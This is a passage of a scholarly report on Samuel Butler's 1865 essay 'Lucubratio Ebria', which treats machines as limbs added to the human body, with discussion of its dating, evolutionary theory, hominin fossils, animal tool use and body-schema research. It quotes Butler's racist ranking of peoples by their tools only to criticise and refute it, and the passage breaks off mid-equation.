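# Machines as limbs of the human body in Samuel Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865)

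## Butler, The Press and his two essays on machines

"Lucubratio Ebria" is a short essay by the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902). The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published it unsigned on 29 July 1865. Butler argues that tools and machines are limbs that humans have added to their bodies, and that the human species now develops mainly by adding more of them.

Butler wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" as a reply to his better-known letter "Darwin among the Machines", which had appeared in the same newspaper, *The Press*, two years earlier. The letter described machines as a new and separate kind of life that would one day rule over people. This report calls that idea the successor view and the essay's idea the limb view. Butler used both in *Erewhon* (1872), the satirical novel that made his name, and he later said that the limb view had led him to *Life and Habit* (dated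 1878), a book on evolution and heredity.

### Butler's life and his reading of Darwin

Butler was a clergyman's son and at first meant to join the clergy. He took a good classics degree at St John's College, Cambridge, in 1858, then moved to London to prepare for ordination and do parish work among the poor. The work led him to doubt that infant baptism had any effect, according to the outline of his life in *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler* (1912), edited by his friend Henry Festing Jones, and he declined to be ordained. He wanted to study art instead, but his father disapproved so strongly that Butler gave up the plan and in 1859 sailed for New Zealand to farm sheep in the province of Canterbury. His station, Mesopotamia, was some 90 miles from Christchurch, but he spent much of his time in town, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a modern history of early ideas about self-reproducing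 machines. One of his close friends there was James Edward FitzGerald, who had founded The Press in 1861. Butler sold the sheep run in 1864, returned to England that autumn, settled in rooms at Clifford's Inn in London and began to train as a painter.

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out at about the time Butler landed in New Zealand, and he read it soon afterwards. In October 1865 he wrote to Darwin that the book had fascinated him from the start, although he knew no natural history. The letter is in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of Butler's colonial journalism edited by his literary executor, R. A. Streatfeild. Butler's first piece inspired by the book was a dialogue in The Press of 20 December 1862, in which one speaker explains Darwin's theory to another who dislikes the book. A copy reached Darwin, who recommended it to a magazine editor for giving "so clear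 and accurate a view" of his theory.

Butler's own example illustrates natural selection, the survival and reproduction of variants that fit their surroundings better than others. Settlers brought cats to Canterbury, where quail were plentiful and nothing hunted the cats. The cats multiplied and ate the quail. Butler's speaker predicts that once they have eaten the larks too, famine will set in, and the weaker, slower and less cunning cats will starve while the others live to breed. Offspring mostly resemble their parents but differ from them slightly, and some of these differences are inherited in turn. A small difference that helps a cat survive the famine will therefore be more common in the next generation, without any cat trying to improve, and another small difference may be added in the generation after that. The speaker says that over hundreds of millions of years, this process could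 produce the whole present variety of species from a few simple forms.

The older theory of the inheritance of acquired characters, which people now link with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, held that offspring inherit whatever their parents gain by use or effort. Butler met a version of it in the quarrel that followed his dialogue. An opponent who signed himself "The Savoyard", and whom Butler believed to be the Bishop of Wellington, quoted Darwin's grandfather Erasmus Darwin, who had reported the speculation that insects got their wings, fins and claws from their "ceaseless efforts to procure their food". The Savoyard had also mocked Charles Darwin over polar bears that swim about catching flies until they get the fins they wish for.

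The bears show how the two theories differ. In the Savoyard's joke, the bear's own wish and exertion produce the fins. Darwin had written in an early edition of the *Origin* that natural selection might make a race of insect-catching bears more and more aquatic, with larger and larger mouths. On his account, the mouths grow larger because bears that happen to be born with slightly larger ones catch more insects and leave more cubs, not because swimming enlarges them.

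In 1863 Butler sided with Charles Darwin against Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, whose speculation he dismissed as the crudest germ of a theory. But Butler did not strictly separate natural selection from use and disuse, and neither did Charles Darwin, who gave use and disuse a minor role. In a note to "Darwin among the Machines", Butler explains that the useless little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe was once a broad, flat base that kept the hot pipe from marking the table, and that "use and disuse" had shrunk it. The limb view also draws on both mechanisms, and Butler's later books rely heavily on use and disuse.

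### The letter of 1863 and the two pieces of 1865

Butler signed the letter of 13 June 1863 "Cellarius", a Latin play on his surname. He starts with the lever, which he considers the ancestor of all machinery, and compares it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Because machines have developed far faster than animals or plants ever did, he proposes to count them as a new kingdom of life, after the vegetable and the animal. They have lines of descent (the watch comes from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century), and their usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for living things. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler says will one day be to them what intellect has been to humans. He predicts that humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are now to humans, inferior but well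 treated, because the machines will still depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction. His stated remedy is to destroy every machine at once and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves the servitude has already begun.

Butler also published the successor view in England. In the preface he wrote in 1901 for a new edition of *Erewhon*, he recalls that in 1865 he rewrote and enlarged the letter for *The Reasoner*, a London paper run by G. J. Holyoake. It appeared there on 1 July 1865 as "The Mechanical Creation", and he later enlarged it again for the novel. Four weeks after the London version, The Press in New Zealand published his correction, "Lucubratio Ebria", in which he calls it "a mistake" to treat machines as living individuals and to expect "their final triumph over mankind".

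Butler probably wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" before "The Mechanical Creation", although it was printed second. *Babbage Meets Darwin* takes this view, following the historian Bruce Mazlish. Near the end of "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler mentions "the late Mr. Cobden". Richard Cobden, the free-trade politician, died on 2 April 1865, so Butler cannot have finished the essay before then. Post from London took roughly two months to reach Canterbury even by the quickest route, so he can hardly have sent it later than the end of May.

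These dates fit Mazlish's order but do not prove it, since Butler might have finished "The Mechanical Creation" well before Holyoake printed it. They do rule out the simplest account, that he believed machines would supplant us, changed his mind and then adopted the limb view. By 1 July the essay calling that belief a mistake was already in the post, yet he still let "The Mechanical Creation", which enlarged on the belief, appear in London. The dates do not show why he allowed this.

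### Whisky in the essay, tea in the letter

The Latin title means roughly "a drunken night-piece". A *lucubratio* is work done by lamplight, or the writing it produces, and *ebria* means drunk. Butler begins by explaining that late in the evening he allows himself a single glass of hot whisky and water, and that at about that hour he is liable to a kind of prophetic influence. He presents what follows as a dream that he knows to be a dream. He compares the truth and fancy in it to Siamese twins, one substance and the other shadow, and says he cannot free either without killing both. He can only show the reader "a draped figure" and leave him to tell the clothes from the body. Some readers, he expects, will see only a drunken dream. He compares himself to the early Christians at Corinth who spoke in unknown tongues, then breaks off and tells the reader to go straight on to the article. In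 the essay's last sentence he returns to this pose and regrets having to leave his dream a fragment.

Butler told his friends in Christchurch something else. With the manuscript he sent a covering letter, from which Festing Jones prints an extract in the *Note-Books*. Hardly a sentence of the article, he writes there, was "written without deliberation", and he adds that he did the work "upon tea, not upon whiskey". He is anxious about it. He asks whether the subject is not worked out, whether the people of Canterbury are not tired of Darwinism by now, and whether the article does him any credit. He has deliberately not sent it to FitzGerald, who would be sure to print it, and prefers to leave the decision to the man he is writing to, as the sterner critic. If that man has doubts he is to take the article to a third friend, "M.", and in a second postscript Butler thinks he had better take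 it to M. in any case. He also picks out a sentence that he expects them to like, the one about a moral government of the world before man came into it. (The printed wording differs a little, so either he was quoting himself from memory or somebody touched up the text.)

The whisky is therefore a literary device. Butler composed the drunkenness as carefully as everything else, so readers have no reason to discount the argument as hasty. This care does not show that he meant every word, because people also take great care over jokes. The covering letter is good evidence of how he worked but much weaker evidence of what he believed. In it he worries about his reputation and the patience of colonial readers, but he does not discuss whether machines really are limbs, at least in the part that Festing Jones printed.

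Butler attributes the mistake about machines to "a previous correspondent of this paper", Cellarius, which was his own pseudonym. Neither piece carried Butler's name, so a subscriber in Christchurch would have taken them for the work of two people who disagreed.

Butler had played this trick on readers of The Press before. In February 1863, under the initials "A. M.", he joined the quarrel over his own anonymous dialogue and criticised its author as rash, pleased with himself and likely to mislead the few people who trusted him. He confessed this to Darwin in October 1865, a couple of months after the essay came out. Two or three people whose opinion he valued had criticised the dialogue in his hearing, he explained, so he had replied in another character. Darwin wrote back that the letter had amused him, especially the part where Butler criticised himself. Much later, in a note that Festing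 Jones quotes, Butler called the whole affair "very young and silly". Writing against himself was a habit by 1865, so it would be unwise to read the phrase about a previous correspondent as a serious recantation.

### The lost copy and the wrong date

Butler either kept no copy of "Lucubratio Ebria" or lost the one he had, and he later misremembered when it was published. In the preface of 1901 he writes that a second article on machines, treating them "from a different point of view", had appeared in The Press shortly after the first. In 1880 he had similarly placed it a few days or weeks after 13 June 1863. It actually appeared a little over two years after the first, by which time he had moved from New Zealand to England.

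Butler missed a chance to recover "Lucubratio Ebria" in January 1902, five months before his death. He sent the editor of The Press a long, friendly letter about old acquaintances, the first locomotive in New Zealand and the authorship of the *Odyssey*, but did not ask about the lost article. The paper's contributors plainly knew of it, because that July O. T. J. Alpers quoted its covering letter in his obituary of Butler there, as Jones (1912) notes in a chronology. The Press reprinted the essay with "Darwin among the Machines" on 25 May 1911, for the paper's fiftieth anniversary. Festing Jones included both in the *Note-Books* the next year, and Streatfeild included them in his 1914 collection.

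Festing Jones assumes that "Lucubratio Ebria" is the second article Butler remembered, but there might have been another, in 1863, that fits Butler's dating. Primrose (1960) raised this possibility in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, a letter to The Press, by asking whether anyone had searched the old files. The editor replied with a candidate, a letter of more than two columns headed "From Our Mad Correspondent" in the issue of 15 September 1863. Joseph Jones, an American scholar whose book *The Cradle of Erewhon* had just appeared, thought it very likely that Butler had written it.

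That attribution may well be right, but Butler's authorship alone would not make the September letter the missing article, because the letter would also have to treat machines as limbs. Three months is also rather long for "a few days or weeks". "Lucubratio Ebria" matches his description in everything except the date, and he was not good with dates. He could place his first dialogue on Darwin only in "1861 or 1862". On the other hand, a failed search of these files proves little. The editor who prepared the anniversary number knew that the dialogue existed but could not find it, and it was found a year later, in the issue of 20 December 1862.

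Butler writes in the essay that a rich man can travel "from here to England" whenever he likes, although he himself was in London at the time. He may have been reworking a draft from his New Zealand years, which would give his memory of 1863 some basis. More likely, he was writing as if he were a local correspondent, as he had done before. His covering letter presents the article as work he is still unsure of and does not mention an older version.

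## How humans came to have limbs outside the body

After an opening about whisky, the essay in The Press turns to animals. Butler writes that no animal has ever modified its own limbs by deliberation or forethought. Over many millions of years, "chances and changes" moulded each species into its present shape, and the creatures neither controlled these changes nor knew what they were for. Butler had described the same process, natural selection, in his 1862 dialogue, using cats and quail as examples. Here he uses ichthyosaurs, which were extinct marine reptiles.

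Butler calls this process a "moral government" of the world, already at work before man came near it. The phrase belonged to natural theology, the attempt to learn about God from nature. Bishop Joseph Butler had given the subject a chapter in *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), where it means that God rewards virtue and punishes vice. Samuel Butler keeps the rewards and leaves out the ruler. Courage, endurance and cunning paid, so the animals that had them bred, and the qualities became more and more hereditary. (Cunning would hardly have been on the bishop's list.)

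Good apes bred good apes in this way until human intelligence "stole like a late spring" upon an ancestor that until then had been a mimic. The creature learned that it could add limbs to its body by forethought, and became what Butler calls a "machinate mammal", a mammal equipped with machines. He calls the added limbs "extra-corporaneous", meaning outside the body, and in *Erewhon* he spells the word "extra-corporeal".

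Butler's argument depends on the difference between evolving a limb and choosing one. A mole's broad forefeet took countless generations to form, and no mole chose them, whereas a man can pick up a spade in the morning and put it down at night. Neill (2014), in *The Machinate Literary Animal*, an article on Butler's evolutionary writing, quotes the passage of *Erewhon* that makes this point, which says that the man with the spade has "taken forethought and added a cubit to his stature". Butler is reversing a passage in the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus asks which of his listeners can add a cubit to his stature by taking thought, and the expected answer is nobody.

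### The stick and the upright ape

The first added limb in Butler's story is a stick, which "a wise monkey" learns to carry. The habit outlives him only because "a useful monkey" copies him.

Butler then compares the species to a child, who crawls, pulls himself up on whatever he can reach, and at last walks alone, though unsteadily for a long time. In its "gorilla-hood" the human race generally carried a stick, and after many million years of this it "became accustomed and modified to an upright position". The stick then became useful for beating younger brothers, and later as a lever. Man thus learnt that he could command limbs other than those of his body. The lever, which headed the family tree of machines in the letter of 1863, is here a walking stick put to another use.

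"Accustomed and modified" combines two processes that modern biologists separate, changes in a body through use and inherited changes in a species. Bones adapt to the forces placed on them, as SciTechDaily's *3-Million-Year-Old Bones Reveal an Unexpected Chapter in Human Evolution* explains, so animals that regularly move through trees tend to have relatively strong arm bones. *Evidence for habitual climbing in a Pleistocene hominin in South Africa* applies similar reasoning to the spongy bone inside the thigh bones of our extinct relatives to infer how they held their hips. An ape that leaned on a stick all its life might well have had slightly different bones from one that did not, but its young would not have inherited the difference. For the species to change, selection would have to favour apes born with hips and spines better suited to standing.

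Carrying a stick could have created the conditions in which such apes did better. Similarly, within the last ten thousand years or so, dairy farming led selection to favour adults who could digest milk among peoples who kept milk animals. So one can correct Butler's mechanism without changing his story much, but the order of events is harder to defend.

Darwin published his own account of the order of events six years later, in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He supposed that some ancient primate began to live less in the trees and more on the ground because its way of getting food or local conditions had changed. Standing on two feet then became an advantage. Arizona State University's *Darwin and Evolutionary Anthropology* summarizes his argument as walking on two legs freeing the hands. Free hands could use stones and clubs. Males who fought with weapons used their large canine teeth less,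 so teeth and jaws shrank, and the brain grew as the mental faculties developed.

Butler's ape comes to stand upright because it uses a stick. Darwin held that standing upright lets the ape use a stick, but he also thought the free use of the hands was partly a cause of the upright posture. He found it very difficult to say how much of the change came from selection and how much from the inherited effects of use, so as late as 1871 he had not ruled out the process that Butler's wording suggests.

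Neither of them had the fossils to settle the question. The review *Dart and the Taung juvenile* (2024) puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at between 10 and 6 million years ago. The oldest fossils of *Australopithecus*, a relative of ours that walked upright, are just over 4 million years old. An earlier candidate for an upright walker is *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, which lived in Chad 7 to 6 million years ago. In January 2026 a team led by Scott A. Williams, a palaeoanthropologist at New York University, argued in *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis* that it shows some of the earliest adaptations to walking on two legs.

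Its limb bones look most like a chimpanzee's in overall shape, but the thigh bone twists inward, as ours does. According to Live Science's *Tiny bump on 7 million-year-old fossil suggests ancient ape walked upright*, a small bump found only in the human lineage convinced Williams. A ligament that steadies the hip attaches there. The fossil remains highly controversial, and other scientists had earlier denied that the shape of the same bone indicated frequent upright walking. Besides the fossil from Chad, *Hairless mutation* (2012) cites a thigh bone of *Orrorin tugenensis* from Kenya, about 6 million years old, as evidence for an early date for upright walking.

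The oldest reported stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Some specialists doubt that date, and the date of about 2.6 million years for the tools from Gona in Ethiopia is more secure. Upright walking is older than any known stone tool, by at least several hundred thousand years if one counts only *Australopithecus*, and by about three million if one accepts the earlier candidates for upright walkers. Scott writes in *This 7-Million-Year-Old Fossil May Reveal When Ancient Humans Started Walking Upright* that upright walking would have emerged long before tool use.

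That objection goes too far, because Butler's first limb was a stick, and sticks rot. All the wooden tools that archaeologists have dug up so far are less than a million years old, so we wouldn't expect to find a stick beside a seven-million-year-old thigh bone even if its owner had carried one. The stone tools count only against a version of the story that begins with flint.

Living apes are a better test. Chimpanzees constantly use sticks but still walk mainly on all fours, so handling sticks is not enough to make an animal upright. Butler might answer that his ape leaned on the stick. The closest recorded case in the wild involves a gorilla. Thomas Breuer and colleagues reported in 2005 that a female in a swampy clearing in the Republic of Congo waded upright into a pool, using a branch to test the depth and support herself. She had already tried the water without it. This shows that an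 ape can think of using a stick for support, but not that doing so ever reshaped a species.

Upright walking may also have begun without the stick. *Hairless mutation* proposes that a mutation deprived our ancestors of their fur and that mothers then had to walk upright because they were holding their babies with both hands. This is as speculative as Butler's account, but it explains the same posture, and no fossil evidence favours his explanation over this one.

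### The hand and the bee

"The mind grew because the body grew," Butler continues. A creature that handles more things becomes familiar with more things, and no organ is as good for holding and examining as the human hand. An opossum's tail can grip, but it is too far from the animal's eyes. An elephant's trunk is better placed, and Butler thinks elephants probably owe their sagacity to it.

Fossil evidence supports this step better than the last one. According to the dating that SciTechDaily reports, the dramatic increase in brain size began roughly 2 million years ago, about when early members of our genus, *Homo*, came to rely more on walking on the ground. That is over a million years after the tools from Lomekwi, so hands were apparently making tools before brains grew large, which is the order Butler gives. This order does not prove that the handling caused the growth. Scientists have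 also proposed language and changes in how our ancestors found food as causes, and Kristian J. Carlson, who led the study of limb bones, suggests that walking greater distances may have played a part.

In Butler's account, intelligence comes to an ape like a late spring and allows it to add a limb, and the new limb then improves that intelligence. These claims are consistent, since a little intelligence could lead to the use of a stick, and using the stick could lead to more intelligence. But Butler doesn't explain how intelligence first arose.

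Butler next asks why the bee, with her wings and her "high civilisation", has advanced no further. He says that her way of life does change, but too slowly for people to see, so it looks the same from century to century. He argues that a society can change only about as fast as the physical powers of its members. A bee's powers are her organs, which natural selection alters very gradually. She is also "poorly off for hands", does not live long, and has never grasped the idea of adding other limbs to her own.

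Human powers include implements, which can change within a lifetime. When somebody invents a better tool, the habits that people formed around the old one no longer fit. Butler therefore calls man "a shifting basis on which no equilibrium of habit and civilisation can be established". He concedes that "certain fundamental principles" will always remain, but does not name any. He thinks that if humans had never acquired mechanical limbs, they would still have advanced, but no faster than other animals do.

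Bees also make something outside their bodies, the comb, but a bee secretes the wax herself and builds much as her ancestors did, so the comb's design changes only as bees change. People can redesign a spade while their arms stay the same. Butler's argument depends on this separate, faster rate of change, which unsettles human habits in a way that being outside the body alone does not. Even so, Butler gives machines too much of the credit, since new religions and systems of law have overturned settled ways of life without any new implement.

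### Chimpanzees, crows and the railway train

Butler says that man differs from the animals in degree rather than in kind in his flesh and blood, senses, appetites and affections. He "stands quite alone", however, in deliberately inventing "such unity of limbs" as the railway train, "that seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". As worded in The Press, this claim is narrower than one about tools in general.

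Other animals use tools too, so a claim that tools in general are unique to humans would not have lasted long. Darwin mentioned in 1871 that wild monkeys break open hard fruits with stones. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, make tools by stripping the leaves from twigs, which they then used to fish termites out of their mounds. Some chimpanzees in West Africa crack nuts with hammers on anvils, while others nearby, with the same nuts and stones available, do not. Gavin Hunt reported in 1996 that New Caledonian crows cut hooked tools from twigs and barbed ones from pandanus leaves. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues described captive crows of the same species that achieved a modest unity of limbs by fitting short pieces together into a tool long enough to reach food.

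Butler's opening sentence about animals still holds, because it concerns the limbs of their own bodies. His remark that the bee never thought of adding limbs also holds. But one can no longer claim that simply having added limbs distinguishes humans from everything else. That claim was already hard for Butler to defend in 1865, since in his own story the first inventor is a monkey.

The train is a better dividing line between humans and other animals. Building one takes iron, rails, a boiler and the accumulated work of people who never met one another. Researchers dispute whether any animal improves its tools from one generation to the next, and if some do, the improvement is small. So man does stand alone in the sense Butler specified. But this may still be a difference of degree rather than kind, produced by a very long run of copying and small improvements that began with the useful monkey.

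### How a plough descends

Copying must also be how people acquire limbs that they did not invent. Butler says that men are not merely the children of their parents, but are also "begotten of the institutions" and of the state of the mechanical sciences into which they are born. "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship," he writes, and of the liberty and knowledge that the printing press has spread. An English baby has no umbrella or watch at birth, but will probably acquire both because of where and when it was born.

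Butler describes this inheritance in Darwin's vocabulary. He says that our ancestors added these things to the limbs they had, that "the new limbs were preserved by natural selection" and incorporated into human society, and that they "descended with modifications". He does not say what competed with what. If selection acted on persons, a family with a better plough would eat better and raise more children, who would inherit the plough. No doubt this happened, but a neighbour could buy the same plough, so ploughs could also spread without passing from parent to child. If selection acted on whole societies, a people with ploughs and ships would outgrow or conquer a people without them. Butler's mention of human society is consistent with this, though he describes no such contest.

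His sentence makes most sense if selection preserves the inventions themselves. Farmers keep the plough that turns heavy soil and let the others rust, and smiths copy the one they keep. But then people are doing the selecting. Two years earlier, in the note to "Darwin among the Machines", Butler had contrasted the prompt action of "human selection" with the slower but surer operation of natural selection, and added that man may make mistakes where nature, in the long run, never does. He drops the distinction in 1865, but it matters because natural selection works without anyone knowing what is useful, whereas a farmer chooses a plough because he judges it useful.

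Asa Gray, the American botanist and friend of Darwin, drew a similar comparison in July 1860, in a review that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes. In his comparison, owners fit a new rig or rudder to an old boat, which corresponds to variation. They keep the best sort for each use, and in time the primordial boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Gray added the condition that boats would have to be able to reproduce ("If boats could engender"), which Butler leaves out.

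Boats do not reproduce, and most of the trouble with comparing them to animals starts there. A builder can copy any boat he has seen. He can put an engine derived from mine pumps into a hull derived from fishing smacks, or revive a design from a drawing after every example has sunk. Once the ancestors of birds and mammals had diverged, neither line could copy a wing from the other. Animals inherit from their parents, while an invention passes just as easily between strangers, and sometimes from children to their parents.

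The builder also alters the boat on purpose, and the essay began by arguing that animals' limbs are not changed this way. In this respect the descent of inventions is closer to the inheritance of acquired characters. That older theory is roughly right about ploughs, except that every child has to learn to use one.

*Babbage Meets Darwin* takes Butler to mean that machines change the environment in which individuals develop and the species evolves. Neill links him to current research on non-genetic inheritance, and quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who hold that culture produces evolutionary processes as real and important as those that shape genetic variation. The essay is closer to that work than to the *Origin*, but the resemblance is loose. Neill bases most of her case on Butler's later books, and she notes that he did not distinguish physical traits from mental events, so he saw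 cultural inheritance as a biological process. Researchers who study how culture and genes affect each other have to distinguish between them.

### The ranking of peoples

Butler still needs evidence that a human society without new limbs would stop advancing. The obvious test would be a people with no mechanical appliances, but he admits that none exist and that none have existed, so far as anyone can tell, for "millions and millions of years". Instead, he ranks peoples by their implements.

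Butler ranks Aboriginal Australians lowest. They have weapons and utensils for cooking and drinking, and he says that a race without these things would be wild animals and "not men at all". Later in the essay he reduces their equipment to little more than a rug and a javelin. He writes that "savage tribes" in general have few implements and so live in a state "scarcely human at all", and that they advance only in step with the creatures they eat. He claims that the Chinese have failed to invent new limbs and that their civilisation has become as fixed as that of the ants. He places the nineteenth-century Englishman above them all. These claims are racist, and Butler gives no evidence for them.

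Butler ranks people by equipment, not blood. He says the institutions and state of science at a man's birth determine whether he has the limbs of an Australian or of an Englishman, and he thinks the difference between rich and poor is now far greater than that between the so-called types of humanity. By this principle, an Aboriginal child who grew up in London with a Londoner's means would have a Londoner's limbs. The ranking is still harmful, because if being human is a matter of equipment, people with less equipment are less human, and Butler explicitly draws that conclusion.

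The descriptions are also wrong. Butler mentions the rug and javelin but omits the spear-thrower, a wooden lever that in effect lengthens the thrower's arm and is as plain an example as any of a limb outside the body. Aboriginal Australians were grinding the edges of stone axes more than 40,000 years ago. Printing, which Butler credits for the liberty and knowledge of the English, began in China centuries before Gutenberg. He also does not mention the Māori, who lived alongside the readers of The Press. Within about two generations of regular contact with Europeans, they had taken up muskets, trading ships and flour mills. These were clearly new limbs, acquired very quickly by a people Butler would have had to place somewhere in his ranking.

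Butler's reasoning is also flawed. He faults the "savage tribes" for having few implements and the Chinese for adding no new ones. Only the rate of addition bears on the claim that man is a shifting basis, because a society with a thousand old tools and no new ones could be as settled as a beehive.

Without the ranking, Butler has no example of a human society that stayed the same because it lacked inventions. His remaining evidence is the bee and the history of his own country. The bee differs from us in so many other ways that its steadiness cannot be attributed to the lack of tools alone. In Britain, machines and habits had plainly changed together, which fits his claim but does not show how the country would have changed without the machines. His account of how people add limbs and pass them on does not depend on the ranking. Without it, though, his further claim that added limbs keep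 human life from becoming fixed is only a reasonable guess.

### What the story does to the letter of 1863

Straight after the passage on the ants and the tribes, Butler begins his correction of Cellarius with the words "It is a mistake, then". The "then" presents the correction as a conclusion, but the preceding steps do not fully support it. Cellarius could have accepted Butler's points about the stick, the hand and the bee and still held that machines will succeed humans. He could reply that a thing may begin as somebody's limb and later become independent. His case rested largely on machines' growing ability to regulate themselves and people's growing subservience to them, and Butler answers neither point in the essay.

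"Lucubratio Ebria" removes one of Cellarius's arguments. Cellarius had taken the speed of mechanical progress as a sign of a new kingdom of life. Butler now credits that speed to human beings, who have found a quicker way to develop than growing new organs. If both accounts explain the speed, it doesn't support one over the other. This weakens the view that machines will succeed humans but doesn't refute it.

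The passage on inheritance partly supports Cellarius. To explain how the new limbs reach later generations, Butler has to say that they descended with modifications. This gives ploughs and ships a lineage of their own, whereas an arm has no lineage apart from that of its body. He also calls people the children of the plough, but a limb is not a parent of the body it belongs to. If the machines of one generation help to form the people of the next, then people and machines influence each other, and calling a machine a limb does not settle which directs the other.

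## What makes a machine someone's limb

Cellarius might reply that a limb can later become independent. Whether it can depends on what Butler means by a limb, which he never defines. In the second half of the essay, he lists things that people own or hire, from an umbrella to a coachman, and counts each as part of somebody's body.

Butler's wording implies three tests for whether a machine is a limb. The first is control, since a limb obeys its owner's will. In The Press, Butler gives the rich man's desires a "helm", to which the rich man can attach a whole army of limbs. The second is power, since Butler counts every new invention as an "additional member of the resources of the human body". The third is attachment. People can put on an added limb and lay it aside, so an Englishman "varies his physique with the changes of the season". Butler reused much of the essay in *The Machines*, the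 part of *Erewhon* that presents a treatise on machinery and a reply to it. According to the reply, the lower animals "keep all their limbs at home in their own bodies", while many of man's lie detached, some of them hundreds of miles away.

Each test rules something out. A prisoner wears his chain, but it takes power away from him. A following wind helps a walker, but he cannot summon it. An arm gives its owner power and is under his control, but he cannot take it off, so it is an ordinary limb rather than an added one.

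### Spectacles, umbrella and watch

Spectacles and false teeth sit closest to the body. The wearer puts them on in the morning and takes them off at night, so they pass the attachment test. Control is less direct, because the wearer moves spectacles only by moving the head. Spectacles also give the wearer a power that most people already have, so the power test has to compare a person with and without the device, rather than with other people. Butler says that a man "grows more complex as he becomes older" and acquires spectacles, and perhaps false teeth and a wig. He thus treats physical decline as a gain in complexity, and by this count a toothless man with dentures is more complex than a youth with good teeth, even though he chews less well.

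The umbrella passes all three tests. Its owner opens it when he likes, it keeps him dry, and he leaves it at home in fine weather. Butler describes it as a naturalist might describe an unfamiliar specimen, calling it an organ that "seems designed" to protect either the clothes or the lungs from rain.

A watch is harder to count as a limb. Butler says that it matters more to a man than a good deal of his hair, and it certainly adds to his powers. But it is useful only because its hands move at the same rate whatever he wants.

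Control could therefore mean that the limb moves as its owner wills, as a spade does, or only that the owner decides when to use it and for what, as with a watch. Butler needs the looser meaning, which has some support because the heart and hair are parts of the body that nobody moves at will. But in that sense, anyone who looks up at the town-hall clock also controls it, so only the attachment test rules it out as a limb of everyone who uses it.

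Butler returned to the subject in his *Note-Books*, where he defines a tool as anything an intelligent being uses "for realising its object". A stone becomes a tool when someone picks it up to drive a nail, and stops being one when it is thrown away. Taken strictly, this would mean that a man loses a limb whenever he puts his umbrella in the stand, whereas in *Erewhon* limbs can lie unused hundreds of miles away. Butler softens the definition by allowing that people commonly call a chisel a tool even in its box, because it was made to be used as one.

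### Tools in the hand

The reply in *The Machines* describes a man digging with a spade. His forearm "has become artificially lengthened", and his hand has become a joint. The spade's handle is like the knob at the end of the upper-arm bone, the shaft is an additional bone, and the iron plate is a new kind of hand.

Butler was describing what the man can do. Neuroscientists have since tested whether the man's nervous system also works as if his arm had grown. They study the body schema, the model of the body's size and position that the nervous system uses to guide movement. The neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes suggested in 1911 that this model can include any object that matters to our movements, even the feather on a woman's hat.

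Atsushi Iriki and colleagues reported the best-known evidence in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996). They trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake, and recorded neurones in a part of the brain where signals from touch and sight converge. Many of these neurones responded both to touch on the hand and to the sight of things near it. During tool use, the area in which they responded to sight grew to include the whole rake, or all the space the monkey could now reach. Macaques do not normally use tools in the wild, and the training took two weeks, according to a later account, *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*. The expansion faded when the monkey went back to using its hand, according to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*. This fits the idea of a limb that one can lay aside.

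Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute this interpretation in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). Iriki's result is suggestive at best. His team trained only two monkeys. They tested the neurones by moving pieces of food towards and away from the hand, and the responses disappeared when they used something inedible, so the neurones may have been responding to the expectation of food. The monkeys may also have tensed muscles that nobody recorded. The expansion did not occur when a monkey merely held the rake, which favours Iriki's interpretation, but his team did not measure precisely whether the expansion matched the rake's reach.

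Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (2009), studied how people move after they put a tool down. In their first experiment, 14 people reached for a block 35 cm away with the bare hand, practised picking it up with a 40 cm mechanical grabber, then used the bare hand again. After using the grabber, they reached more slowly. The hand had a lower top speed and took longer to reach it, but the way the fingers closed on the block did not change. A second group of 18 people showed the same changes on five of the six measures. Both groups also pointed more slowly, although they had not practised pointing with the tool.

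To check whether tired arms could explain the result, the researchers had 17 people train with a 300-gram wrist weight, as heavy as the grabber, and found no change. In the last experiment, 12 blindfolded people pointed with the left hand to places where an experimenter had touched the right arm. After using the grabber, they placed the elbow and the middle fingertip farther apart than before. The effects on reaching and pointing lasted at least 10 to 15 minutes.

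*Tool-use* (2016), a review from Cardinali's group, reports that people with naturally long arms reach in much the same way as people who have just used a grabber, which supports treating the slower reach as a sign of a longer arm. In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the neuroscientist Michael Arbib suggested instead that people move more slowly just after giving up a tool because they are less confident. Cardinali replied that they had handled the grabber well from the start. Lack of confidence also would not obviously explain why blindfolded people pointed to their elbow and fingertip as if the two were farther apart, although Arbib suggested that they might have been pointing within an altered space and not to an altered arm.

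Later experiments support the effect but make it harder to interpret. *Somatosensory-guided tool use modifies arm representation for action* (2019) found it in people who used the tool blindfolded. *Tool use imagery triggers tool incorporation in the body schema* (2014) reported that imagining using a tool slowed people's later reaching, while imagining a bare-handed grasp did not. Because these people had attached nothing, the change in movement cannot by itself show that someone has gained a limb.

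People can also feel through a tool. In *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (2018), Miller, Montroni and colleagues had groups of 10 or 20 people hold a wooden rod and judge where along its length an object had touched it. They judged accurately, and did better when they moved the rod against the object than when the object struck the rod.

The rod has no nerves, so its vibrations must carry the information to the hand. A struck rod vibrates in several patterns at once, called modes. Its displacement at position $x$ and time $t$ is the sum

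$$u(x,t)=\sum_n a_n(t)\,w_n(x),$$

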